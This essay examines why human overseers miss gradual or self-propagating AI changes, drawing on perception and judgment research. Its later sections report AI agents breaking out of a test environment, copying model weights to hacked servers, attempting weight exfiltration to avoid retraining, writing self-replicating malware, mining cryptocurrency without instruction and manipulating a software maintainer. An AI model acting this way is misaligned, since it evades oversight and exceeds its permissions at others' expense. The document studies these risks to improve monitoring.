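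The quick changes could have distracted people from the slow one, so Frey and colleagues showed 58 other people videos that contained only a slow change. These people reported 4 of 174 changes. In another experiment, 82 people watched five videos in a row and reported 0.7% of the slow changes. This shows that slow changes can be very hard to notice, but the rate may not be typical, because Frey and colleagues had picked videos in which nobody had noticed the slow change before.

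Frey and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any changes but never mentioned that a change might be slow, so some may have faintly noticed a color shifting and not thought it worth reporting. Every video contained a slow change, so there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate sensitivity, which is the problem Wixted warned about. But the lack of warning makes the task more like that of an overseer who has no idea that permissions are building up. David's students, by contrast, knew what kind of change to look for.

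The comparison with oversight is limited. A log has no transients, since a line recording a new permission looks much like the thousands of lines around it, whether the agent gained one permission or fifty at once. An overseer who opens the list of permissions once a month is more like someone in the blank-screen condition, but with a month-long blank and a far more crowded picture, and has to rely on memory or keep a copy of the old list. The experiments are more directly relevant to live displays of agents' activity. They suggest that watching such a display continuously would be a poor way to find a slow change, even for someone looking for one.

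### Judging whether something has changed

An overseer's evidence is usually noisier than the photographs, in which a color had either changed or it hadn't. For example, an agent that requests access to an unusual database three times in a week may have started to behave differently, or it may have had three unusual tasks.

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied how people judge evidence of this kind. A computer drew ten colored balls, one at a time, from a bin of mostly red balls. Before any draw, it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew exactly how the bins differed and how likely a switch was, so Massey and Wu could compare their answers with the correct ones.

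The correct answer depends on two features of the setting as well as on the balls. One is the chance of a switch before each draw, q. The other is how informative a ball is, d, which is the number of times more likely a blue ball is to come from the blue bin than from the red one. If the odds of a switch are the probability that it has happened divided by the probability that it hasn't, then after a blue ball:

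new odds = d × (old odds + q) / (1 − q)

If the first two balls are blue, the odds in a stable setting with noisy evidence (q = 5%, d = 1.5) rise from 0 to 0.08 and then to 0.20, a probability of 17%. In an unstable setting with precise evidence (q = 20%, d = 9), they rise from 0 to 2.25 and then to 27.6, a probability of 96%. Someone who sees two blue balls and estimates about 60% in both settings overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second.

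Massey and Wu found that people tend to respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. They call this system neglect. In their first experiment, 40 participants underreacted to blue balls in 11 of 12 settings. A blue ball typically raised their estimates by 11.5 percentage points less than it should have in the most unstable and precise setting, and by 3.4 points less in the most stable and noisy one.

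In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. This time they overreacted overall. They changed their predictions after 16% of balls, while the best strategy would have changed them after 11%. In the most stable and noisy setting, they began to predict blue when the true chance that the bins had switched was, on average, 11%, but in the most unstable and precise setting they waited until it was 90%. The 90% figure exaggerates their delay, because a single blue ball in that setting can raise the probability from about 20% to about 75%, so even a perfect predictor would seldom start to predict blue at a probability close to 50%.

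People are therefore not always slow to accept that something has changed. System neglect predicts that overseers will be relatively slow where agents change often and the records are clear, as in a company that installs a new model every few weeks and logs everything each model does. The same overseers should be relatively quick to raise false alarms where agents rarely change and the warning signs are vague. Real overseers may do worse than the students in both cases, since nobody tells them the values of q and d.

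The bins switched all at once, so noise was hiding a sudden change rather than a gradual one. However, a 2011 study by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, cited in *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), found system neglect when the quantity itself changed continuously. Li and colleagues replicated the original pattern with 240 students and tested whether practice removes it. Each student played 20 rounds in a single setting and learned after each round when the switch had happened. Across all rounds, 43 of 48 comparisons between settings went in the direction that system neglect predicts, and in the last four rounds, 40 of the 48 still did.

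The students who improved were mostly in settings with precise evidence. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to consistent feedback, where the response that would have earned the most in one round also did well in the others. In noisy settings, what students learned in one round was often wrong for the next. Overseers usually have a worse problem, because if they miss a gradual change and nothing obvious goes wrong, they get no feedback.

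### Misconduct that grows in small steps

Someone may also notice each step of a change but accept it because that step is only slightly worse than the one before. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported strong evidence of this, but Bazerman no longer stands by the paper.

In the first study, 76 people acted as auditors. They saw photographs of a jar of pennies worth about $10, each with somebody's estimate of the amount, and could approve an estimate only by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. For half of them, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates over the last six rounds. The gradual group reportedly approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the abrupt group.

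In the second study, 74 people went through a similar sequence, then estimated the contents of some jars themselves and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's averaged $10.23. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that slow inflation had partly changed what people believed was in the jar.

Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report the source of the data in their joint papers, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper. Bazerman never had the raw data. In February 2025 he wrote on the site that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. Readers should therefore give the paper's numbers almost no weight.

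Even if the numbers were sound, the first study could not show whether auditors failed to notice a bad estimate or noticed it and chose not to act. An auditor who approved a $14 estimate earned 4% of it, or 56 cents. Approving a bad estimate carried a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty, or 50 cents on average. An auditor who knew the estimate was false would therefore still come out about six cents ahead on average by approving it.

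*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the opportunity straight away than when they had first engaged in minor forms of it. This is evidence against the related idea that people slide into serious wrongdoing through a series of minor acts. The experiments were about committing misconduct, not overlooking it, so they don't contradict the idea that gradual misconduct escapes notice. But they are a reason not to believe in a slippery slope just because it sounds plausible.

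A better reason to worry about small steps is that even an attentive person can miss their combined effect by comparing each step only with the one before. Suppose the company with a hundred agents started the year with 2,000 permissions, and the agents gained 100 more each month. A manager compares each month's total with the previous month's and asks questions if it has risen by more than 10%. The increase is 5% in the first month and only 3.2% in the twelfth, when the total goes from 3,100 to 3,200. The manager never asks, and might even conclude that the growth is slowing down, although the agents now have 60% more permissions than they started with. A manager who compared each total with the one from the start of the year would have asked in the third month.

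This is a shifting baseline, a standard of what is normal that changes along with the thing it is supposed to measure. People often have good reason to let a baseline change. If the company has taken on more work, last January's permissions are a poor guide to what its agents need now, and a manager who judged agents by them would raise constant false alarms. But when a baseline updates automatically, bad changes come to seem normal as easily as good ones. Someone has to decide whether the new level is acceptable, and a manager who looks only at monthly differences never has to do so.

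### Trends within a training run

The best-documented AI case of gradual change occurred during a model's training, before release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks, and each time it succeeds, training makes whatever it did slightly more likely in future. If the model succeeds by breaking a rule and the automatic grader misses it, training reinforces the rule-breaking too.

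OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes such a case. It covers the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from past training and evaluation runs, including the models' written reasoning. In one of the training runs behind the model that was mainly responsible, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their computing environment, especially when their assigned tools weren't working, and this sometimes earned them a reward. Cheating on tasks in general had also become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident.

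OpenAI also measured how often the agents communicated with one another without authorization. Over one training run, the overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

When the worst part of a total is small, it can grow while the total stays flat. OpenAI does not give the underlying numbers in the text, so the example below is invented. Suppose early in training there are 200 unauthorized messages per 10,000 tasks, of which 2 are serious. Later there are still 200, but 20 are serious. Serious messages have become ten times as common, while minor ones have fallen only from 198 to 180. Someone who looks at the total sees no change.

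Even if the minor messages had not declined, the total would have been a poor warning, rising only from 200 to 218. If the messages occur independently, a count that averages 200 typically varies by about 14 (the square root of 200) from one sample to the next, so a rise of 18 could easily be chance. A count that averages 2 typically varies by only about 1.4, so the same increase, from 2 to 20, almost certainly isn't chance.

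Separating the two counts requires deciding what makes a message serious. OpenAI did this after the incident, and says that hindsight had made it better at finding this kind of behavior. The distinction would have been less obvious beforehand. OpenAI points out that most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut.

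The case shows that dangerous behavior can build up gradually during training and that an overall rate can hide it. It is much weaker evidence about human attention. The trends became visible only once OpenAI had sorted and counted the records, so the staff did not miss them the way Frey's participants missed a car changing color. OpenAI also chose these training runs because they had led to an incident. If the behavior rose just as sharply in runs that caused no trouble, the rise would be a less useful warning than it now appears. Checking this would require reviewing those runs in the same way.

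## Processes that copy themselves, from exponential growth to AI replication

The hundred agents in the earlier example gained 100 new permissions a month, however many they already had. A process that copies itself grows differently. Its rate of growth depends on how much of it already exists, because each copy can make further copies. This is self-propagation, and infections and compound interest both grow this way. If the doubling time T stays the same, a starting number N₀ becomes, after time t:

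N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose one unauthorized copy of an AI system is running, and the number of copies doubles every three days. On day 15 there are 32. An overseer who assumes the count will keep growing by 31 every 15 days forecasts 63 copies on day 30, but there will be 1,024. If the overseer instead extrapolates from the latest three days, when 16 copies appeared, the forecast rises only to 112.

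Suppose a response team can remove 20 copies a day. The number of copies grows by about 26% a day, so the team can keep up as long as there are fewer than about 77. The count passes 77 near the end of day 18, but the straight line doesn't reach 77 until day 37. On day 15, the overseer therefore thinks the team has three weeks left, when it has less than four days.

### Exponential growth bias

People tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage, which is called exponential growth bias. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that if the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people's answers fitted a multiplier of αe^(βb), with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. This means people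 usually used less than a fifth of the exponent. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone who sees 32 copies on day 15 would expect 64 on day 30, almost the same as the straight-line forecast.

Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of an exponentially growing series did not help them extrapolate it. People extrapolate shrinking series better. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, about a quarter of those who saw decreasing numbers extrapolated them correctly.

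*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) treats the 1975 experiment as a case study of flawed research that scientists increasingly cited during the COVID-19 pandemic. There is also other evidence for the bias. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extrapolated trends in scatterplots. They were accurate with straight lines but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

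*Intuition and exponential growth* tested people on nearly the same growth as in the example of the copies. They estimated how far a disease would spread in a month from just under a thousand cases. One group was told the daily growth rate, and the other was told the doubling time.

| What people learned | Median answer | Correct answer | Share showing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
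| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |
| Grows 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |

Growing 26% a day is almost the same as doubling every three days, but the median answer was 17 times higher when people were told the doubling time instead of the daily rate. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the difficulty of compounding a percentage in one's head. That makes it look more like a by-product of general mental limits than a specialized blindness to things that multiply.

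People are even worse at judging the benefit of slowing growth. Cutting the daily rate from 26% to 9% would have prevented about 986,000 cases, but the median estimate was 8,600. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compared these estimates with the same people's forecasts for fast and slow growth. Between 66% and 76% of them, depending on how the rate was presented, gave a benefit smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. An overseer who makes the same mistake will see little point in a measure that only slows replication.

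In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, people guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. This is weaker evidence that people misunderstand exponential growth than it looks, because they were guessing past figures. Someone who understood exponential growth but hadn't followed the news might still guess similar numbers for each day.

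Short instructions helped. In a second study, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that people often forget that the spread speeds up, and that US cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses followed the true curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the others did (p = 0.019). In a third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as those who answered directly. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024).

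Earlier researchers had found the bias hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more receptive to correction in 2020 because the virus mattered to them and was constantly in the news. Overseers may lack that motivation, but working through the doublings one at a time takes only a minute and doesn't require it. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people's forecasts also came close to the truth when they saw the data on a logarithmic scale.

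People with more of this bias also tend to make worse financial decisions. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys that asked people what it would cost to repay a $1,000 purchase in twelve installments, and what interest rate that implied. Households with more bias borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other household characteristics. This is a correlation, but it is some evidence that the bias isn't limited to laboratory puzzles.

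A low forecast can also be sensible. Real growth usually levels off, as when a disease runs out of people to infect, and someone who has learned this may expect any steep curve to flatten. AI copies would also run out of suitable machines. If only 2,000 machines were available and growth slowed in proportion to the share already taken, there would be about 680 copies by day 30 instead of 1,024, which is still more than ten times the straight-line forecast. On day 15 there would be 31 or 32 copies either way, so the early counts are almost useless for predicting where the growth will stop.

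### Infection and disgust

People do notice some things that spread by copying themselves. They avoided infections long before anyone knew about germs, and rotting meat, vomit and open sores disgust most people at once. Many people even refuse a glass of juice after a sterilized cockroach has touched it, as though brief contact were enough to spoil the whole glass. With real germs that is often a good rule, since a few bacteria can become millions. The smoke detector principle also makes it plausible that this caution evolved, because skipping a safe meal does little harm and eating a contaminated one can kill.

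Humans are therefore not blind to all propagation, since disgust helps them avoid sources of infection they can see or smell, or have heard about. But disgust doesn't help them estimate how many people will be ill in two weeks. It also fails when the cue is missing, as with people who passed on the coronavirus before they had symptoms.

Software has few such cues. The smell of rotting meat is a good warning because the microbes multiplying in the meat produce it. An unauthorized copy of an AI model produces no comparable sign. It can be identical to a copy that the company installed on purpose and run on the same kind of machine. Whoever controls a malicious program can also disguise it. Security teams can create cues, such as an alert when a very large file leaves the network, but someone has to think of them in advance and take the alerts seriously.

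### Systems that copy their own weights

Several kinds of AI replication need separate treatment because they leave different traces. A system may copy its own weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. An agent may start other agents, an instruction may spread from one agent to another, or a trait may pass between models through training data.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divided the copying of weights into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them elsewhere and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 7% of them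 will score 50%. RepliBench also tested the skills separately, so it couldn't show whether a model could combine them.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by telling an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Model doing the copying | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
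|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen rows show self-replication in the strict sense. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. Their results suggest what open models may be able to do with their own weights once they are as capable.

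In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. But in a series of tests with the larger Qwen model, the first, second and third steps succeeded only 19%, 9% and 6% of the time. With one attempt at each step, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three, though a real replicator could keep trying.

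The targets were also easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no other defenses, and the agent could get the passwords and knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough processors.

Smaller models may not need such servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work for the AI company Anthropic, looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand television boxes. In October they estimated that small models were months away from being able to replicate on such devices, with a doubling time of days. In one test, a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

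*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports more of Zhou and Freeman's results. GLM-5.2 tried to spread a much smaller model across eight machines in an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman also split a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen television boxes at $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. But Kimwolf, a network of hacked devices like these, infected more than two million at its peak, enough to run about 133,000 copies at fifteen boxes each.

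*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes another prototype, from researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that uses the processors of hacked computers to work out how to attack other computers.

In all of these tests, the people who noticed the copying were the researchers who had set it off, so the tests don't measure how long an unsuspecting overseer would take to notice. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's 2024 report, which puts the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at ten days. But that figure covers intrusions of all kinds, many of which move far less data than a copied model. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected such transfers to generate a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network. Hintze (2026),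 in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, likewise writes that the covert spread of a current model "would be easy to detect".

Air and colleagues reply that AI companies often move large models and start new servers, and that the agents in the study transferred the files in several ways. Both sides may be right, depending on where the transfer happens. A 119-gigabyte transfer should stand out at an accounting firm but could easily pass as routine at an AI laboratory. Probably nobody is monitoring a television box in someone's living room.

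There is also little sign so far that models replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But models can attempt it under particular pressures. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control.

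Exact copies help defenders, because someone who identifies one can search for files that match it. Hintze adds that a lineage of exact copies can't evolve, because evolution requires inherited variation. He built tiny language models that reproduce, with errors, by writing out the program that trains the next model. In the simplest version, every error was fatal to the offspring. A larger model could teach a successor only part of its knowledge, and the process was slow and expensive.

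Copies with identical weights can still get better at spreading by inheriting notes from earlier copies. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, according to 华尔街见闻, agents left debugging notes for the next generation, which raised the installation success rate from 45% to as much as 84%.

### Agents that start agents and instructions that spread

An agent can multiply without copying any weights if it can start other agents. Many systems allow this on purpose, so that an agent can split up a large job. If every agent starts three helpers, and the helpers do the same, four rounds turn one agent into 121. All of them may use the same copy of the model on the company's own servers, so there is no large file transfer for network monitors to flag. The growth shows up instead in the company's usage records and its bill. These agents are easier to shut down than ones that have copied their weights elsewhere,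 because the company can cut off access in one place, as long as it knows they are there.

In May 2026 the evaluation organization METR published a report, written with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, on how these companies use unreleased models internally. As podcast host Robert Wiblin summarizes it, AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside AI companies, in pursuit of goals the company might not share. This is a claim about what the models are able to do, and a small deployment might not grow. But a rogue agent with permission to start other agents could use it to multiply.

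Agents can also release a replicator that contains no AI, which someone watching only for copies of the model would miss. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other During Simulated Testing* describes a test in which several agents, unaware of one another, each had to convert the same system into a different programming language. When the agents detected conflicting activity, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to attack their rivals, and tried to hide the malicious code.

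Instructions can also spread between AI applications, and a few sentences among thousands of ordinary messages are much harder to spot than a transfer of 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues describe a computer worm made of text, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated in 2024. Many AI applications look up stored documents and messages before they answer. If one of these contains a hidden instruction, the application may follow it and pass the same text on to other applications.

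Whether such an instruction spreads widely depends on how many other agents each affected agent passes it to, on average. If the average is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one agent affects about two in total and then dies out. If it is 1.5, the outbreak grows. A filter that blocks a little over a third of the messages would stop that growth by bringing the average below one. People badly underestimate the benefit of slowing exponential growth, so overseers may wrongly reject such a filter because it lets most of the messages through.

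### Traits in training data

Replication is hardest to notice when one model's output becomes another model's training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that this can pass on traits that appear nowhere in the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes comes to prefer cats too.

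Nobody could detect a love of cats by reading those numbers, so an overseer who reads the training data has, in effect, a d′ of zero.

But the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained the student with LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of adjustments. The effect was strongest when the adjustments were neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the opening instructions, or system prompt. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 13% when there was none, compared with 9% before training.

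Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way of passing on traits. This is reassuring about accidental transmission but less reassuring about testing, because an overseer who used the wrong system prompt would have seen 13% and concluded that almost nothing had happened. Some student models mentioned wolves less than 1% of the time under one prompt and over 90% under another.

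*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) adds another limit, since traits passed much less strongly between different models than within the same one. But traits can cross between model families when the training data are ordinary text instead of numbers, according to earlier work by Draganov and colleagues described in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026). Filters in that work did not reliably remove the trait, even when they were designed to look for it.

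*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) shows that the visible content of training data can be misleading. A teacher model with an unsafe habit produced records of agents at work, and researchers filtered out the unsafe actions before training a student model on the rest. The student picked up the unsafe habit even though the remaining actions were milder than those in records from an ordinary model, and copying only what was visible should have made it more cautious.

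In the same study, simple statistics did better than reading. A program that only counted words separated the two sets of records perfectly, largely because the biased teacher wrote plans of 9 to 14 words, while the ordinary model's plans were about 65 words long. This shows that the sets differed, but not that either was dangerous. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases* used standard measures of word meaning to work out what the hidden bias was about, without knowing it beforehand. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) found that most of the transfer came from the 12% of tokens where two teachers' choices diverged. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced transfer to 14% of its usual level.

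A trait passed from teacher to student would propagate itself only if students became teachers and each passed it to more than one other model before it faded. These experiments don't show how long people would take to notice a trait they hadn't planned. They might not notice it until someone happened to test for the right behavior with the right prompt.

### Too fast for human review

Replication can be fast, although the claim about oversight groups it with slow change. In Air and colleagues' tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If there were 2,000 vulnerable machines and every copy made another each hour, copies would occupy half of the machines within about 11 hours. Even if only 6% of hourly attempts succeeded, they would reach half in five and a half days, well before the ten-day median for detecting an intrusion. At the three-day doubling time of the earlier example, reaching half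 would take about 33 days.

Exponential growth bias matters most in the slowest of these cases, because an overseer has time to see the count rise, forecast its growth and act, and a bad forecast could waste most of that time. If copies double every hour, a team that removes 20 a day can't remove even the first copy before it doubles, since each removal takes 72 minutes. Even with a perfect forecast, that team would need automatic limits set before the first copy appeared, such as a cap on how many agents one agent may start.

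## Accumulation of resources, permissions and influence

A fixed number of AI agents can become more dangerous by collecting passwords, computing time, money or access to more of a company's systems. To judge the danger, an overseer needs to know how much the agents hold in total, but weekly reports and alerts often show only what the agents have just acquired.

A quantity that builds up over time is called a stock, and the rates at which things enter and leave it are its flows. The water in a bathtub is a stock, with the tap as its inflow and the drain as its outflow. At any moment:

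stock = starting amount + everything that has come in − everything that has gone out

A stock rises whenever its inflow exceeds its outflow, even if the inflow is falling. Turning down the tap makes a bath fill more slowly, but the water level drops only when water drains out faster than it comes in.

Suppose a small group of agents starts with 100 permissions. Each week, the company revokes six and grants fewer new ones than the week before.

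| Week | Granted | Revoked | Net change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | +14 | 114 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | +10 | 124 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | +6 | 130 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | +2 | 132 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 130 |

The agents' total number of permissions rises for four weeks, and at the end of the fifth it is still 30% higher than at the start. A manager who receives only the number of new grants, which falls by 80%, may conclude that the agents' access is shrinking. If the company keeps granting four permissions a week and revoking six, the total will take another 15 weeks to get back to 100.

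### Working out a total from its flows

Many people, including those with technical training, find this kind of reasoning difficult. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. More people entered than left until minute 13, and more left than entered after that, so the store was fullest at minute 13. It was emptiest at the end, because it lost twice as many people after minute 13 as it had gained before.

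Nearly all of the students could read the graph, with 96% finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for the fullest moment was minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. The assumption is correct when the net inflow grows exponentially, although people tend to underestimate that kind of growth.

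Cronin and colleagues tried several ways of helping people:

- **Less data.** With 12 minutes of data instead of 30, 52% of students shown a line graph found the fullest moment and 41% found the emptiest. Bar graphs raised this to 69% and 55%, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Tables and written descriptions did no better than graphs.
- **A familiar setting.** Of 13 people who saw the same problem as water flowing through a bathtub, 23% found the fullest moment.
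- **An incentive.** Some students could leave an hour-long session as soon as all their answers were right. On their first attempt, 16% found the fullest moment, compared with 19% of students who had no such incentive. Learning that their answers were wrong helped only slowly.
- **A warm-up exercise.** 37 students wrote down how many people were in an empty store after each of five minutes, if ten entered and five left every minute. Almost half got this wrong, and most of those wrote "5" every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

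Another experiment included a case much like the permissions example. About 35 MIT students saw a constant outflow and an inflow that fell steadily but stayed above the outflow until the end, and had to sketch the number of people in the store. Just over half drew the right curve, which rises and gradually levels off. About 21% drew a straight rising line, and only about 15% drew a falling one. Most of these students would therefore have realized that the agents' permissions were still increasing. The worst mistake, thinking that the total is falling, is less common than the department-store results might suggest, at least among people who can see both flows. A manager who sees only the grants doesn't have the information to avoid it.

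This differs from slow change blindness because the students were looking at the relevant numbers and drew the wrong conclusion from them. It also doesn't look much like an evolved specialization. Cronin and colleagues suggest that schools may strengthen the habit by giving children so many problems in which one quantity is proportional to another.

### Better questions and better charts

People do much better when the question directs them to the overall pattern. In *Seeing the forest for the trees predicts accumulation decisions*, Fischer and Gonzalez (2013) gave 148 people the department-store graph with two sets of questions. On the usual questions, about when the store was fullest and emptiest, 20% and 16% answered correctly. The other set asked whether more people were entering or leaving during each half of the graph, and then whether the number in the store was increasing, decreasing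 or stable. On those last two questions, 57% and 77% answered correctly.

Some of this improvement comes from the second set being easier. Its questions had three possible answers, so a third of guesses would be right. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to roughly 35% and 65%. The questions also divided the graph at the turning point, which is the hardest part of the original problem. But an overseer can use the same help. A weekly report could easily include the question "Are we granting more permissions than we revoke?", and the answer shows whether the total is rising. Asking overseers whether they feel sure would be less useful, since people's confidence in their answers to the usual questions was unrelated to whether they were right.

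Adding pictures or symbols to graphs doesn't seem to help people judge totals. In *Iconic signs and stock flow performance*, Brockhaus and Sedlmeier (2018) added pictures of babies and coffins to graphs of births and deaths. Only 36% of people who saw graphs with pictures or symbols answered both questions about the total correctly, no better than people who saw plain lines.

The simplest remedy is to show people the total so they don't have to calculate it. This strongly affects their judgment, but not always for the better. Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio (2021), in *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, showed people US employment figures that included 2009, when the country was still losing jobs but at a slowing rate. Of those who saw the total number of jobs, 84% said the economy had worsened that year, while 77% of those who saw the monthly changes said it had improved.

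In another experiment, 605 people made forecasts from invented data. In one case, the total had been rising by less and less each year.

| Chart | Forecast a further rise | Forecast a further rise, among people who read the chart correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 96% | 97% |
| Totals and changes | 72% | 68% |
| Changes only | 15% | 25% |

Misreading the chart explains only part of the difference, because people who understood it still tended to extend whichever trend they saw. Spiller and colleagues don't call either format correct, and the permissions example shows why. At the end of week four, a manager who had seen only the totals (114, 124, 130, 132) would probably expect another rise, while one who had seen the net changes (+14, +10, +6, +2) would probably expect a small fall, which is what happens. A report should include both, because the totals are better for judging how much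 access the agents have and the changes are better for predicting when it will peak.

### Agents that acquire more than their task requires

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a real case of an agent taking resources. The team was using reinforcement learning to train an agent called ROME. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. These included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing huge numbers of calculations.

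The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team compared the times of the alerts with the agent's records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had been using processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one instance it had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could let someone bypass the firewall's rules on incoming traffic.

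The graphs that the team used to follow ROME's training showed no sign of the problem. The firewall caught it, probably because criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hacked servers and security companies have learned to recognize the traffic. Because the firewall detected suspicious traffic and not the computing time the agent had taken, an agent that reserved extra processors without sending unusual traffic might not have set off the alarm. Noticing the problem was also only the first step, because the team still had to find out that their own agent was responsible.

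*Let It Flow* calls the behavior an "instrumental side effect" of training, which suggests that the agent acquired resources as a means to some other end. That may be right, but the paper doesn't show that mining helped the agent do anything. It also doesn't say how much computing time the agent used or how long the agent had been mining before the first alert.

Agents may also start with more access than their task requires. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. The actions included an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to manipulate a project's maintainer into giving approval. The agents didn't have to escape the test environment, because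 it already gave them more access than the testers meant them to use. An overseer who watched only for newly acquired permissions would have missed these actions.

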